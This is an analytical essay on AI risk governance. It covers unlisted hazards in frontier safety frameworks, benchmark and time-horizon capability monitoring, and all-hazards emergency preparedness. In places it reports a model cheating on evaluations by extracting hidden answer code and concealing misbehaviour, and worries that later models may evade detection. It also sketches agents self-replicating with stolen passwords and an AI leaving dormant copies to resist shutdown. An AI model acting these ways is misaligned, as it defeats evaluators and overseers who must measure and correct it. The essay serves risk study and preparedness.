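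Outsiders may learn little from this, as OpenAI's response shows. The company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, both as a public summary of how it meets the Code and as the framework that California's law requires. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

In the new document, OpenAI writes that it has "a variety of structured processes" for identifying systemic risks. It draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on advice from academics, other outside experts, industry bodies and governments. The resulting list contains the same four risks that the Code already specifies.

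OpenAI may have searched carefully and found nothing else serious enough to include, or it may have started from the four compulsory risks and not gone much further. The published account of risk identification doesn't show which, because it names no other risk that OpenAI considered and rejected. It also gives no team, timetable or level of model access for the search, so it would probably still score poorly on SaferAI's checklist. If OpenAI published the rejected candidates with a sentence of explanation for each, outsiders could judge whether it had searched carefully.

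OpenAI's definition narrows the search further, to "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", including cases where a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A company can reasonably say that it cannot assess a risk nobody could foresee. It can still keep a safety margin for such risks, but the definition gives it no reason to. Harms that build up across many small events also fit the single-incident example poorly.

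OpenAI is more likely to notice an unlisted harm after it has begun. The company's incident response plan covers a broad range of events, and reports can come from employees, users, regulators, the press or automated monitoring. Staff then look for the root cause and may hold a retrospective. A surprising incident could lead OpenAI to add a new category.

### Three duties and a minefield

Developers who search for risks missing from their lists may not find them all, so they also have to decide how to act while some remain unfound. Collman, Rogero and Brewer treat this as a separate duty in their April 2025 essay, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI, though the series gives its authors' personal views.

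They argue that a framework should help a developer manage the threats it understands, improve its understanding of the others, and allow for those it still does not understand. They compare this to crossing a minefield. Someone who walks around the mines they can detect and builds a better detector is still at risk from the mines it misses. To reduce that risk, they might take fewer steps or decide not to cross.

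Collman and colleagues reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They found that most of the companies tried to manage the threats they understood and some made progress on finding others, but that the companies made little provision for the rest. This criticism covers OpenAI's 2023 framework, which included a search for unknown unknowns. OpenAI promised to identify new categories of risk "as they emerge", but the reviewers object that a risk can do damage before anyone identifies it.

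Older industries offer examples of both kinds of protection. According to Collman and colleagues, petroleum companies often call a risk "unknown" if the organisation did not expect it, even when an individual knew about it. The companies' investigations of accidents and near misses include procedures for documenting such risks, which management must then accept or reduce. Nuclear plants have enough redundancy that operators can often recover from several failures that have never happened before.

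Extra margin can also make up for poor understanding. Engineers used to build pressure vessels with thicker walls because they could not calculate loads precisely. The added thickness protected against many errors at once, but Collman and colleagues note that such designs could still fail in unexpected ways, such as brittle fracture. A margin helps only if the unforeseen problem strains the part the engineers strengthened.

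OpenAI keeps a kind of safety margin when it treats a model as having High capability because it cannot rule out that level. This protects against inaccurate tests for listed hazards, but it protects against an unlisted hazard only if the same safeguards happen to work against that hazard too.

Collman and colleagues also argue that, because abilities tend to improve together, a model that crosses a threshold on Google DeepMind's list may also have crossed thresholds for dangers that are not on it. Training the model to refuse requests in the listed area may do nothing about those other dangers. On this view, a developer whose model crosses any threshold should look for unlisted dangers as well as apply the safeguards for the listed one.

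One weakness of this argument is that it requires protection against everything but gives little guidance on what to build. Collman and colleagues would accept that stopping is sometimes the right response. They think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with the current level of understanding. A reader who thinks disaster is much less likely could accept all three duties and still want a way to decide how much caution the last one justifies.

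### Putting a number on what is missing

Collman and colleagues propose that developers estimate the total risk they are taking, including from dangers they have not anticipated. Developers should also state how much risk they would accept after applying their safeguards, and explain how they arrived at each figure. A rough estimate would be enough, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe through unanticipated pathways.

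One reason to ask about the total risk is that many small risks can add up. In the version of its policy that Collman and colleagues reviewed, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that no threat model it left untested represented a substantial risk. That promise covers each threat model separately, but not their combined risk. Suppose there are 50 untested threat models, each with an independent 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic could be right that none of them is a substantial risk on its own, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe would still be 1 − (1 − 0.002)⁵⁰, or about 9.5%.

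A risk can be left off a list because it is poorly understood. Anthropic, for example, acknowledged that highly persuasive AI could be dangerous, but left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the ability well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that Anthropic could have left it out on the grounds that the chance of catastrophe was below some stated figure, but that lack of understanding is not evidence of low risk.

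The obvious objection is that any figure for unanticipated dangers would be invented, because developers have no past catastrophes of this kind from which to calculate a rate and no list of causes to add up. NASA, which Collman and colleagues cite for publishing its estimates of catastrophic failure, can at least test the parts of a spacecraft. Experts can be badly wrong even about a hazard they know well, as the forecasters in Hong and colleagues' virus-making trial were. The trial's result could correct them, but a guess about unlisted catastrophes might go uncorrected for decades.

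Collman and colleagues answer that even an order-of-magnitude guess is useful, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 2% or a 0.2% chance. Suppose a developer will accept a total risk of at most 1%, and named hazards still pose a 0.5% risk after safeguards. Small risks roughly add up, so the developer can go ahead if the risk from everything else is 0.2%, but not if it is 2% or 20%.

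The best reply to the objection is that a developer that goes ahead without mentioning *U* still relies on a number, because it is acting as though *U* were no more than 0.5%. That figure is as invented as a published one, and nobody outside the company can challenge it.

The same calculation also shows how the number could mislead. The decision depends entirely on *U*, the quantity with the least evidence behind it, and a developer that wants to release a model has a strong incentive to choose 0.2%. Collman and colleagues argue that competition pushes companies to play down their risks, and that pressure would affect a published estimate too. They would welcome the resulting debate, since outsiders could challenge the figure and the reasoning behind it. But the criticism helps only if someone other than the developer can act on it. Collman and colleagues suggest that if companies will not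 publish their estimates, auditors and regulators with the power to halt development could see them in private.

More immediately, developers have not supplied the other two numbers. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, even for the hazards on its list. In its 2026 document, OpenAI says it now estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of its four categories, including loss of control, but its risk analysis section gives no figures. OpenAI estimates the risk of loss of control even though it calls most of its tiers for that risk "exploratory", so poor evidence is not a good reason for it to refuse to estimate *U*. Still, an estimate of *U* alone would not be enough to decide whether to proceed.

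It is therefore worth asking developers to give the number as a range, with reasons, alongside a stated limit on total risk. Treating it as a measurement or using it to rank companies would be a mistake. A developer could start with how often past harms fell outside existing lists, though that record helps predict future harms only if AI risks follow a similar pattern.

### Why a list makes the remainder look small

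Even an honest estimate of *U* is likely to be too low if the person making it has just read a list of named hazards. The classic evidence is a 1978 experiment by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. They showed people a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that won't start. One branch was "all other problems", and people estimated how much of the total belonged to each branch.

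The experimenters then removed some of the branches. The removed causes still stop cars from starting, so people should have moved their whole share to "all other problems", but they moved too little of it.

Suppose that people looking at a full diagram give 30% to the battery, 25% to the fuel system, 35% to the ignition and 10% to all other problems. If the diagram omits the ignition branch, "all other problems" should rise to 45%. Someone who raises it only to 20% underestimates the missing causes and overestimates the battery and the fuel system by a combined 25 percentage points.

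Part of this behaviour has a sensible explanation. A person who sees a diagram may assume that whoever drew it included the common causes, so anything missing must be rare. That assumption is often good for a mechanic's diagram, but it is poor for a list of AI hazards if the developer left some out because it could not test for them, as OpenAI's "measurable" criterion allows. A reader who takes such a list as a guide to where the danger lies will put too little of it under "other".

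The experiment concerned a familiar machine whose faults mechanics can count, so it cannot show how large the error would be for AI. A developer could measure that by repeating the experiment with its own risk assessors. One group would see the full list of hazards and another would see the list with two removed. Both would estimate the share of severe risk that comes from hazards not on their list. The second group's estimate should be higher by roughly the share that the first group assigned to the two removed hazards. If it were not, the developer would know that its list was lowering assessors' estimates of unlisted risk. It could then ask assessors to estimate that risk before they see the list.

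## What broad capability monitoring can detect

Experts can look for hazards that haven't been named yet by imagining them, or by watching what AI systems do and investigating when something changes. Observers in 2026 relied mostly on indexes that combine many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), estimates of the longest tasks a model can complete, and records of models in use.

### One score from many benchmarks

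The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, according to its *Overview*. Epoch uses a technique from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who took different exams. A plain average of the scores would work badly because developers don't all test their models on the same benchmarks, and a benchmark stops being informative once every new model scores close to 100%.

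The technique described in Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and slope *α* for each benchmark. The slope reflects how sharply the benchmark separates models close to its difficulty. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ), where *x* = *α*(*C* − *D*), so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all these values together from the available results, then sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

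The same gain in capability can raise scores by very different amounts on different benchmarks. Epoch gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI might think progress had suddenly sped up.

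A rise in the index means that a model does better across many different tests, so untested skills have probably improved too, and some of those could be dangerous. The index doesn't identify the dangerous skills. It also doesn't show how much more dangerous the model has become, because equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in ability. *General capability – and capabilities generally – have no good y-axis*, a forum essay, compares the index with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

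### The length of task a model can complete

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a unit that is easier to picture, the *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task that a model would complete half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a human expert. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

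METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the model attempt each task six times. The January 2026 version of the set contained 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR then fits a curve of the same shape as Epoch's, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ), where *x* = *β*(log *h* − log *t*), *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* sets the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

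Performance varies a lot around this average. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

A longer horizon suggests that a model can complete more steps without human help. This matters for cyberattacks and loss of control, since a model that loses track of its task after ten minutes is unlikely to evade its developers' control for long. But most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a long horizon in software is weak evidence of a model's ability in, for example, laboratory biology.

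The horizon is also better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how capable any one model is. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow.

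An observer who treated every doubling of AI time horizons as the same amount of progress would have overestimated the early gains. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder after that. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

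### Watching models in use

Benchmarks show what a model can do in a test, which may not match what it does in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's coding agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for running finished models.

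In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data of this kind that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Benchmark designers favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. This is a good reason not to treat METR's horizons as forecasts of office work. It is less reassuring about dangerous tasks such as cyberattacks, which may resemble the benchmarks more than they resemble office work, because the attacker can often check at once whether an attempt has worked.

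Observers can also look for effects outside the laboratory. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that major organisations disclosed about 1,500 high- or critical-severity software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given the model to selected companies in April so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

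The number of flaws found depends on how hard people look as well as on how good their tools are, so the count alone doesn't show that the new model was far better at finding them. Anthropic's programme came with up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one more vulnerability, of low severity, and raised four false alarms.

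The spike also consisted of flaws that companies had disclosed, often to get them fixed, so it was partly a sign of better defence. Records of use are closer to real harm than benchmarks are, but a rise in them could come from greater ability, more effort or better reporting.

A fall in observed misbehaviour can be just as hard to interpret. In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and also learned from OpenAI about incidents inside the company. The model sometimes cheated and concealed its misbehaviour. METR (2026) found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this, since more serious tendencies would probably have been discovered too. METR could become more worried if later models showed far less misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

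### When a general score can replace a specific test

Broad monitoring can replace a specific test only if the dangerous ability closely tracks general ability. If it did, an institute could establish once that models scoring around 150 on Epoch's index can carry out a certain kind of attack, and then monitor only the index. If the two were only loosely related, a given index score would correspond to a range of possible abilities, and the institute would still need the test to place a model within that range.

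Statisticians measure how closely abilities move together by the share of the variation in test scores that one common factor explains. Even when that share is high, a model's score on a particular test can differ substantially from what its general ability predicts. If the common factor explains 80% of the variation, the remaining 20% corresponds to a typical deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45 standard deviations. A model of exactly average general ability would typically score that far above or below average on a particular test.

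The common factor's share also depends on which models the researcher compares. Models from several years differ greatly in general ability, which makes the common factor look dominant, while the newest models are much more alike. In the same invented example, suppose that the variation due to general ability is only a tenth as large among this year's leading models and the specific variation stays the same. The common factor's share then drops from 80% to 0.08 / 0.28, or about 29%. An institute deciding whether to test the latest model needs the 29% figure, but a study covering many years of models would produce the 80% figure.

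Epoch's method can hide a jump in one domain. It gives each model a single capability score and treats departures from the expected benchmark results as noise, with some benchmarks noisier than others. If a new model does about as well as expected on twenty benchmarks and far better on one, the method will treat most of the difference as noise. That is sensible if the benchmark is faulty, but not if the model has acquired a new skill.

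The index can also miss a jump because it contains no suitable test. Its pool has almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. As a partial remedy, Epoch re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in one domain. For example, a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does better in mathematics than its overall score would suggest. Epoch had to add 34 cybersecurity benchmarks before it could make this comparison for cybersecurity.

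Epoch scales these domain scores so that every domain improves at the same overall pace as the general index. The scores can therefore show that one model has jumped ahead in cybersecurity, but not that cybersecurity has been improving faster than every other domain for years.

### The cyber jump of 2026

Cybersecurity provided a real test of the condition in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, measures a time horizon for cyber tasks alone. This horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than that of METR's main measure. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the older rate and about 5.9-fold at the newer one.

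AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, "substantially exceeded" both trends, and that it was unclear whether this was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. A newer version of Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, one of which no earlier model had completed.

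Epoch's cyber index gives a similar result, with Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Epoch considers the evidence clear for developing exploits, which means turning a known flaw into an attack, but is much less sure about finding flaws.

General measures alone would have given an observer less reason for alarm. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could argue that the rate of progress on Epoch's index had not changed, apart from a possible step at Mythos. AISI similarly found that the 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks had been doubling every 4.2 months, and that including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only to 4 months.

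The evidence that cyber ability diverged from general ability is weaker than it looks. If Mythos also made a jump in general ability, that may explain part of its jump in cyber ability. The general measures gave little warning partly because they covered these models poorly. METR had measured only an early version of Mythos Preview, and by August its public tracker still had no result for GPT-5.5.

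The safer conclusion is that cyber and general ability rose together, but not closely enough for a measure of one to replace a test of the other. At AISI's February rate, the length of cyber task that models can complete would grow about 2.8-fold in seven months. A defender who inferred cyber ability from the trend in general ability could have prepared for attacks much simpler than those the new models made possible.

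The general trend also appeared steady because it excluded models that the public could not use. METR examined Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks and reported in November 2026. Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, which included three unreleased models, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. Outsiders who track only public releases may notice an acceleration months late.

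### Where the measurements run out

A task can separate two models only if at least one of them sometimes fails it. When a model completes nearly every task, the evaluator knows that its time horizon is long but can't tell how long. METR reached this point in May 2026, when it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

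AISI had the same problem. Its longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI could still calculate a time horizon only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text a model processes. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate one.

The limit makes old and new models comparable, but it also understates what the new ones can do. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated network attacks and thinks results would probably improve further with more. An attacker will spend as much as the attack is worth, so tests with a low limit are useful for following a trend but underestimate the present danger.

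GPT-5.6 Sol showed how badly a measurement can break down. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its horizon depended on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
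|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Each method has some merit. A model that steals the answer has not shown whether it can do the task, but discarding such attempts left METR without data on several of the longest tasks. The cheating is also evidence of a worrying ability, since extracting hidden code is close to what an intruder does.

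METR still had to reach a judgement, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models on software and research tasks. That was probably the best anyone could do. But people monitor capabilities largely to find out when a model departs from the trend, and they can't find that out by assuming the trend holds.

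METR has since extended its tests, and on 20 November 2026 it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

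Adding longer tasks lets a test measure more capable models for a while, and adding open-ended ones shows whether progress extends beyond problems that a computer can grade. Both take a lot of work, because people have to do the long tasks or judge the open-ended answers. Even the older tests usually took METR one to two weeks per model. METR also warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

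### Using a general score to time specific tests

A critic could accept everything so far and still object that nobody can tell from a general score what to do. An institute that learns a new model has gained five points doesn't know whether to consult a virologist or a network engineer.

A general capability score can't replace tests for specific hazards, but it can help decide when to repeat them. Suppose an institute repeats its biology and cyber tests whenever the best model's score on a general capability index rises by five points. If the score rises by 15 points a year, the institute tests every four months. If progress doubles in speed, it tests every two months. If it kept testing every four months instead, twice as much progress would occur between tests.

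The EU's Code of Practice has a rule of this kind, which still applies to the developers that have signed it. If a new model beats an older one on general benchmarks, the developer can no longer skip external evaluation on the grounds that the two are similarly safe, though another exemption may still apply. The same condition covers benchmarks for the specific risk, in case a model improves sharply in only that domain.

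Saturated benchmarks weaken this rule. If the older model already scores close to the maximum, a much more capable successor may score only slightly higher. A developer could then honestly meet the condition and still release a more dangerous model without a new evaluation. The rule works only if someone keeps replacing the benchmarks with harder ones.

Anthropic uses general progress, rather than tests, as a trigger for safeguards. The threshold is the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. When the hazard is AI speeding up the building of better AI, measuring the pace of general progress is nearly the same as testing for the hazard itself.

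It is hard to tell when a company has crossed such a line. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had reached it. METR's later estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace is just under two, but the confidence interval extends well to either side. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence for that figure from the public report. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, who thinks, based on the report, that Anthropic has already crossed the line.

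With an interval that wide, a developer that waits until it is sure will probably act late. It could instead act when the upper end of the interval reaches the threshold, but this would cause some false alarms. A false alarm does fairly little harm if it only brings forward a test, and much more if it stops a release. General scores are therefore better suited to triggering tests than pauses.

The timing of a trigger also depends on what counts as a new model. Between two rounds of AISI's testing, Mythos Preview improved enough to complete a simulated attack that no model had completed before, though Anthropic had not released it as a new model. A rule that applies only to new releases would have missed this improvement. An institute could instead run a short set of general and domain-specific tests on each major version, and run the full evaluation only on versions that improve on either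 kind of test.

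## Preparing for harms without naming them

Broad monitoring can reveal that AI systems have changed, but people may have to respond before they understand what the change means. Emergency managers face the same problem with floods, fires and epidemics. Their all-hazards approach rests on three premises:

1. Different disasters call for many of the same responses.
2. Building a shared capacity once therefore costs less than building it into a separate plan for each disaster.
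3. The same capacity will also help in disasters that nobody listed.

The United States plans for disasters in this way. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a federal system with 32 core capabilities, meaning things that responders must be able to do. Planners consider which realistic threats would be hardest to manage, what damage they would cause and what the country would need to cope. They still name hazards, but use them to work out what the shared capabilities must handle.

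How much a government saves by sharing preparations depends on how much its plans have in common. Suppose it prepares for *n* hazards, and each plan has a common part that costs *s* and a special part that costs *d*. Separate plans cost *n*(*s* + *d*), while sharing the common part reduces the total to *s* + *nd*. For five plans that would cost £10 million each, sharing a common part that costs £6 million cuts the total from £50 million to £26 million. If the common part costs £1 million, the total falls only to £46 million. The calculation also assumes that emergencies happen at different times, because a shared team may not be able to respond to two at once.

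Whether shared capacity helps in an unlisted disaster depends on how closely that disaster resembles the listed ones. A team that has practised for floods and fires knows how to evacuate people, which would help after a chemical spill but not if a faulty software update disabled the country's payment systems.

### Common causes and weak points

In *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Rumtin Sepasspour, who had worked in the Australian prime minister's department, extended the approach to disasters that threaten the whole world. He distinguished two kinds of policy. *Overarching* policy manages global catastrophic risks as a set, for example through a single risk assessment or warning system. *Cross-cutting* policy deals with an area, such as health care, infrastructure or foreign relations, that affects several of these risks.

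A national office that receives warnings about any catastrophe, including one involving AI, would be overarching. Preparing hospitals to work without a network connection would be cross-cutting, because it would help during a cyberattack, a solar storm or a network shutdown meant to contain an AI system.

Sepasspour also argues, in *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats* (2023), that these threats have common drivers, such as geopolitical competition and technological advancement. This is a reason to study them together, but knowing a common cause helps a planner only if somebody can change it, and a government can train a response team far more easily than it can reduce geopolitical competition.

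Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that research on human extinction has concentrated too narrowly on hazards. They write risk as a product:

Risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to be harmed by it, and exposure is the contact between the two. For example, an earthquake is a hazard. A badly built house is vulnerable to it, and is exposed if it stands in an earthquake zone. Because the formula multiplies the factors, halving any one of them halves the risk.

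A government can often reduce vulnerability without knowing which hazard will come. Liu and colleagues list weaknesses such as dependence on a few staple crops and security flaws in computer chips used worldwide. They also worry about gradual collapses with no spectacular cause, the "boring apocalypses" of their title. AI might contribute to one if job losses, automated cyberattacks and propaganda left the public distrustful and governments less able to cooperate on other dangers. Barak's "hot mess" scenario is similar. Liu and colleagues warn that if policymakers have a simple technical fix for the most obvious hazard, they may adopt it and neglect the rest.

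The formula is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation, because AI can change several factors at once. A model that finds software flaws gives attackers a new tool and also reveals weaknesses nobody knew about. Liu and colleagues make an exception for hazards so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that made this region of space uninhabitable.

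If an AI system far more capable than people would belong to that exception, preparing for loss of control would not help, and only preventing such a system would. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that preparation could still make a difference, because even a superintelligent system cannot get round physical and mathematical limits. It suggests building cryptographic authorisation into the hardware of autonomous systems and giving people a physical way to shut down energy infrastructure quickly. Such measures might make an otherwise irreversible loss of control reversible, though extremely costly to reverse. The system might still persuade a person to let it through, but persuasion can fail or attract attention.

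### Adapting to abilities that have already spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that attempts to restrict dangerous AI will become less effective. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more organisations can build a given model, and some will release it without safeguards. Restrictions also hinder beneficial uses, since a model that refuses questions about viruses is less useful to medical researchers.

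Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to adapt as well, by reducing the harm from an AI ability once it has spread. They compare this with adapting to climate change, which receives about 27% of climate finance according to an OECD estimate they cite. Society can intervene at three points. In their example, criminals use AI to write emails that trick a company's employees into giving access to sensitive files.

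- *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The company could make its employees' contact details harder to find.
- *Defence* makes the attempt less likely to succeed. Employees could learn to recognise such emails, and only a few of them would have access to the files.
- *Remedy* limits the damage after the attempt succeeds. The company could keep false documents among the real ones, so that a thief would not know which to trust.

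To choose such measures, society has to repeatedly identify and assess the risks, find and assess possible responses, put the best ones into practice, and measure how well they work. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to carry out this cycle.

The cycle starts with a threat model, so it still requires naming hazards. The general capacity is the ability to name a new hazard quickly and act on it. This is difficult even for a slow and familiar harm. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its consequences.

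For AI, this capacity begins with a reporting channel. Wasil and colleagues propose a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, and regular government interviews with AI developers' employees, who are often the first to notice a dangerous ability. But an official who receives an alarming report may not know whom to tell, and a senior official may not see why a model that is good at AI research matters to national security. To address this, they also propose a permanent AI emergency preparedness office to write response plans, coordinate agencies and alert the president.

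Somebody also needs the authority to halt a system. In the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, the government has 48 hours to stop development, secure the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and bring experts together. A response team could lose much of that time finding out who can lawfully order the halt. Regular drills would expose this problem before an emergency.

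### What governments have set up

China has gone furthest in fitting AI into a general emergency system, at least on paper. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as threats to monitor and prevent, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). In September 2025 a national standards committee issued a response guide for generative AI providers. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and uses the same four phases that China uses for other emergencies: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

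An early test came in 2026, after Chinese technology companies and local governments rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Central regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises over concerns about data security. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. An industry alliance advised users to monitor the agent in real time and stop any abnormal behaviour. Existing bodies were able to act on a new kind of product, though the harm was far from catastrophic.

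Zhang and colleagues find that China's current rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. To prepare for catastrophes, they recommend that regulators require developers to adopt safety frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They would thus use named hazards to fill in the early phases of a general emergency plan.

In Europe and the United States, the firmest deadlines are for reporting. Developers that follow the EU's Code have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Since January 2026, large developers in California have had 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027. These deadlines give officials earlier warning,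 but they don't provide a plan for responding. When Wasil and colleagues reviewed American arrangements in 2024, AI was missing from the federal government's National Preparedness Report.

Even a long list of hazards can omit AI. A United Nations briefing, *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), drew on a UN catalogue of 302 hazards. The catalogue did not seem to include any of the AI hazards that global catastrophe researchers discuss. An all-hazards system tends to prepare for the hazards its planners know, so someone still has to check for hazards they have missed.

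### Two AI emergencies compared

The case for general preparedness is strongest if very different AI emergencies need much the same response. In one emergency, someone might get a model to design a dangerous pathogen, and the design might leak onto the internet. In another, an autonomous AI agent might use stolen passwords to keep copying itself to new computers.

| Task | Leaked biological design | Fast-spreading agent |
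|---|---|---|
| Finding out | Reports from developers, users and researchers | The same reports, plus unusual activity at cloud-computing companies |
| Taking charge | A team that can reach developers, experts and foreign governments | The same team |
| Halting the model | Prevents new designs but leaves the leaked one in circulation | Stops copies that the developer controls but not those elsewhere |
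| Stopping the harm | Screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for outbreaks, making tests and vaccines | Cancelling stolen passwords, isolating networks, removing hidden copies |
| Time available | Probably weeks or longer, because someone must make the pathogen | Possibly hours |
| Looking after people | Hospital care, medicines and public information | Backup power, food and medicine supplies, and public information |
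| Learning afterwards | An investigation that encourages staff to admit mistakes | The same |

The two responses overlap most at the beginning and the end. Both need people who can receive a warning, take charge and tell the public what to do. If the emergency does serious damage, both also need medical supplies and working infrastructure. But stopping the harm would be mostly the job of virologists in one case and network engineers in the other, and neither group could replace the other.

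Preparations may overlap only partly, even within one named hazard. Gruetzemacher argues that loss of control needs more than one response framework. If several AI systems accidentally drive one another into a damaging spiral, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, to disconnect the systems and allow a quick restart. An AI system that deliberately resists control might leave dormant copies and wait for the restart, so responders would need to escalate their measures and keep them in place until they verified that the threat was gone.

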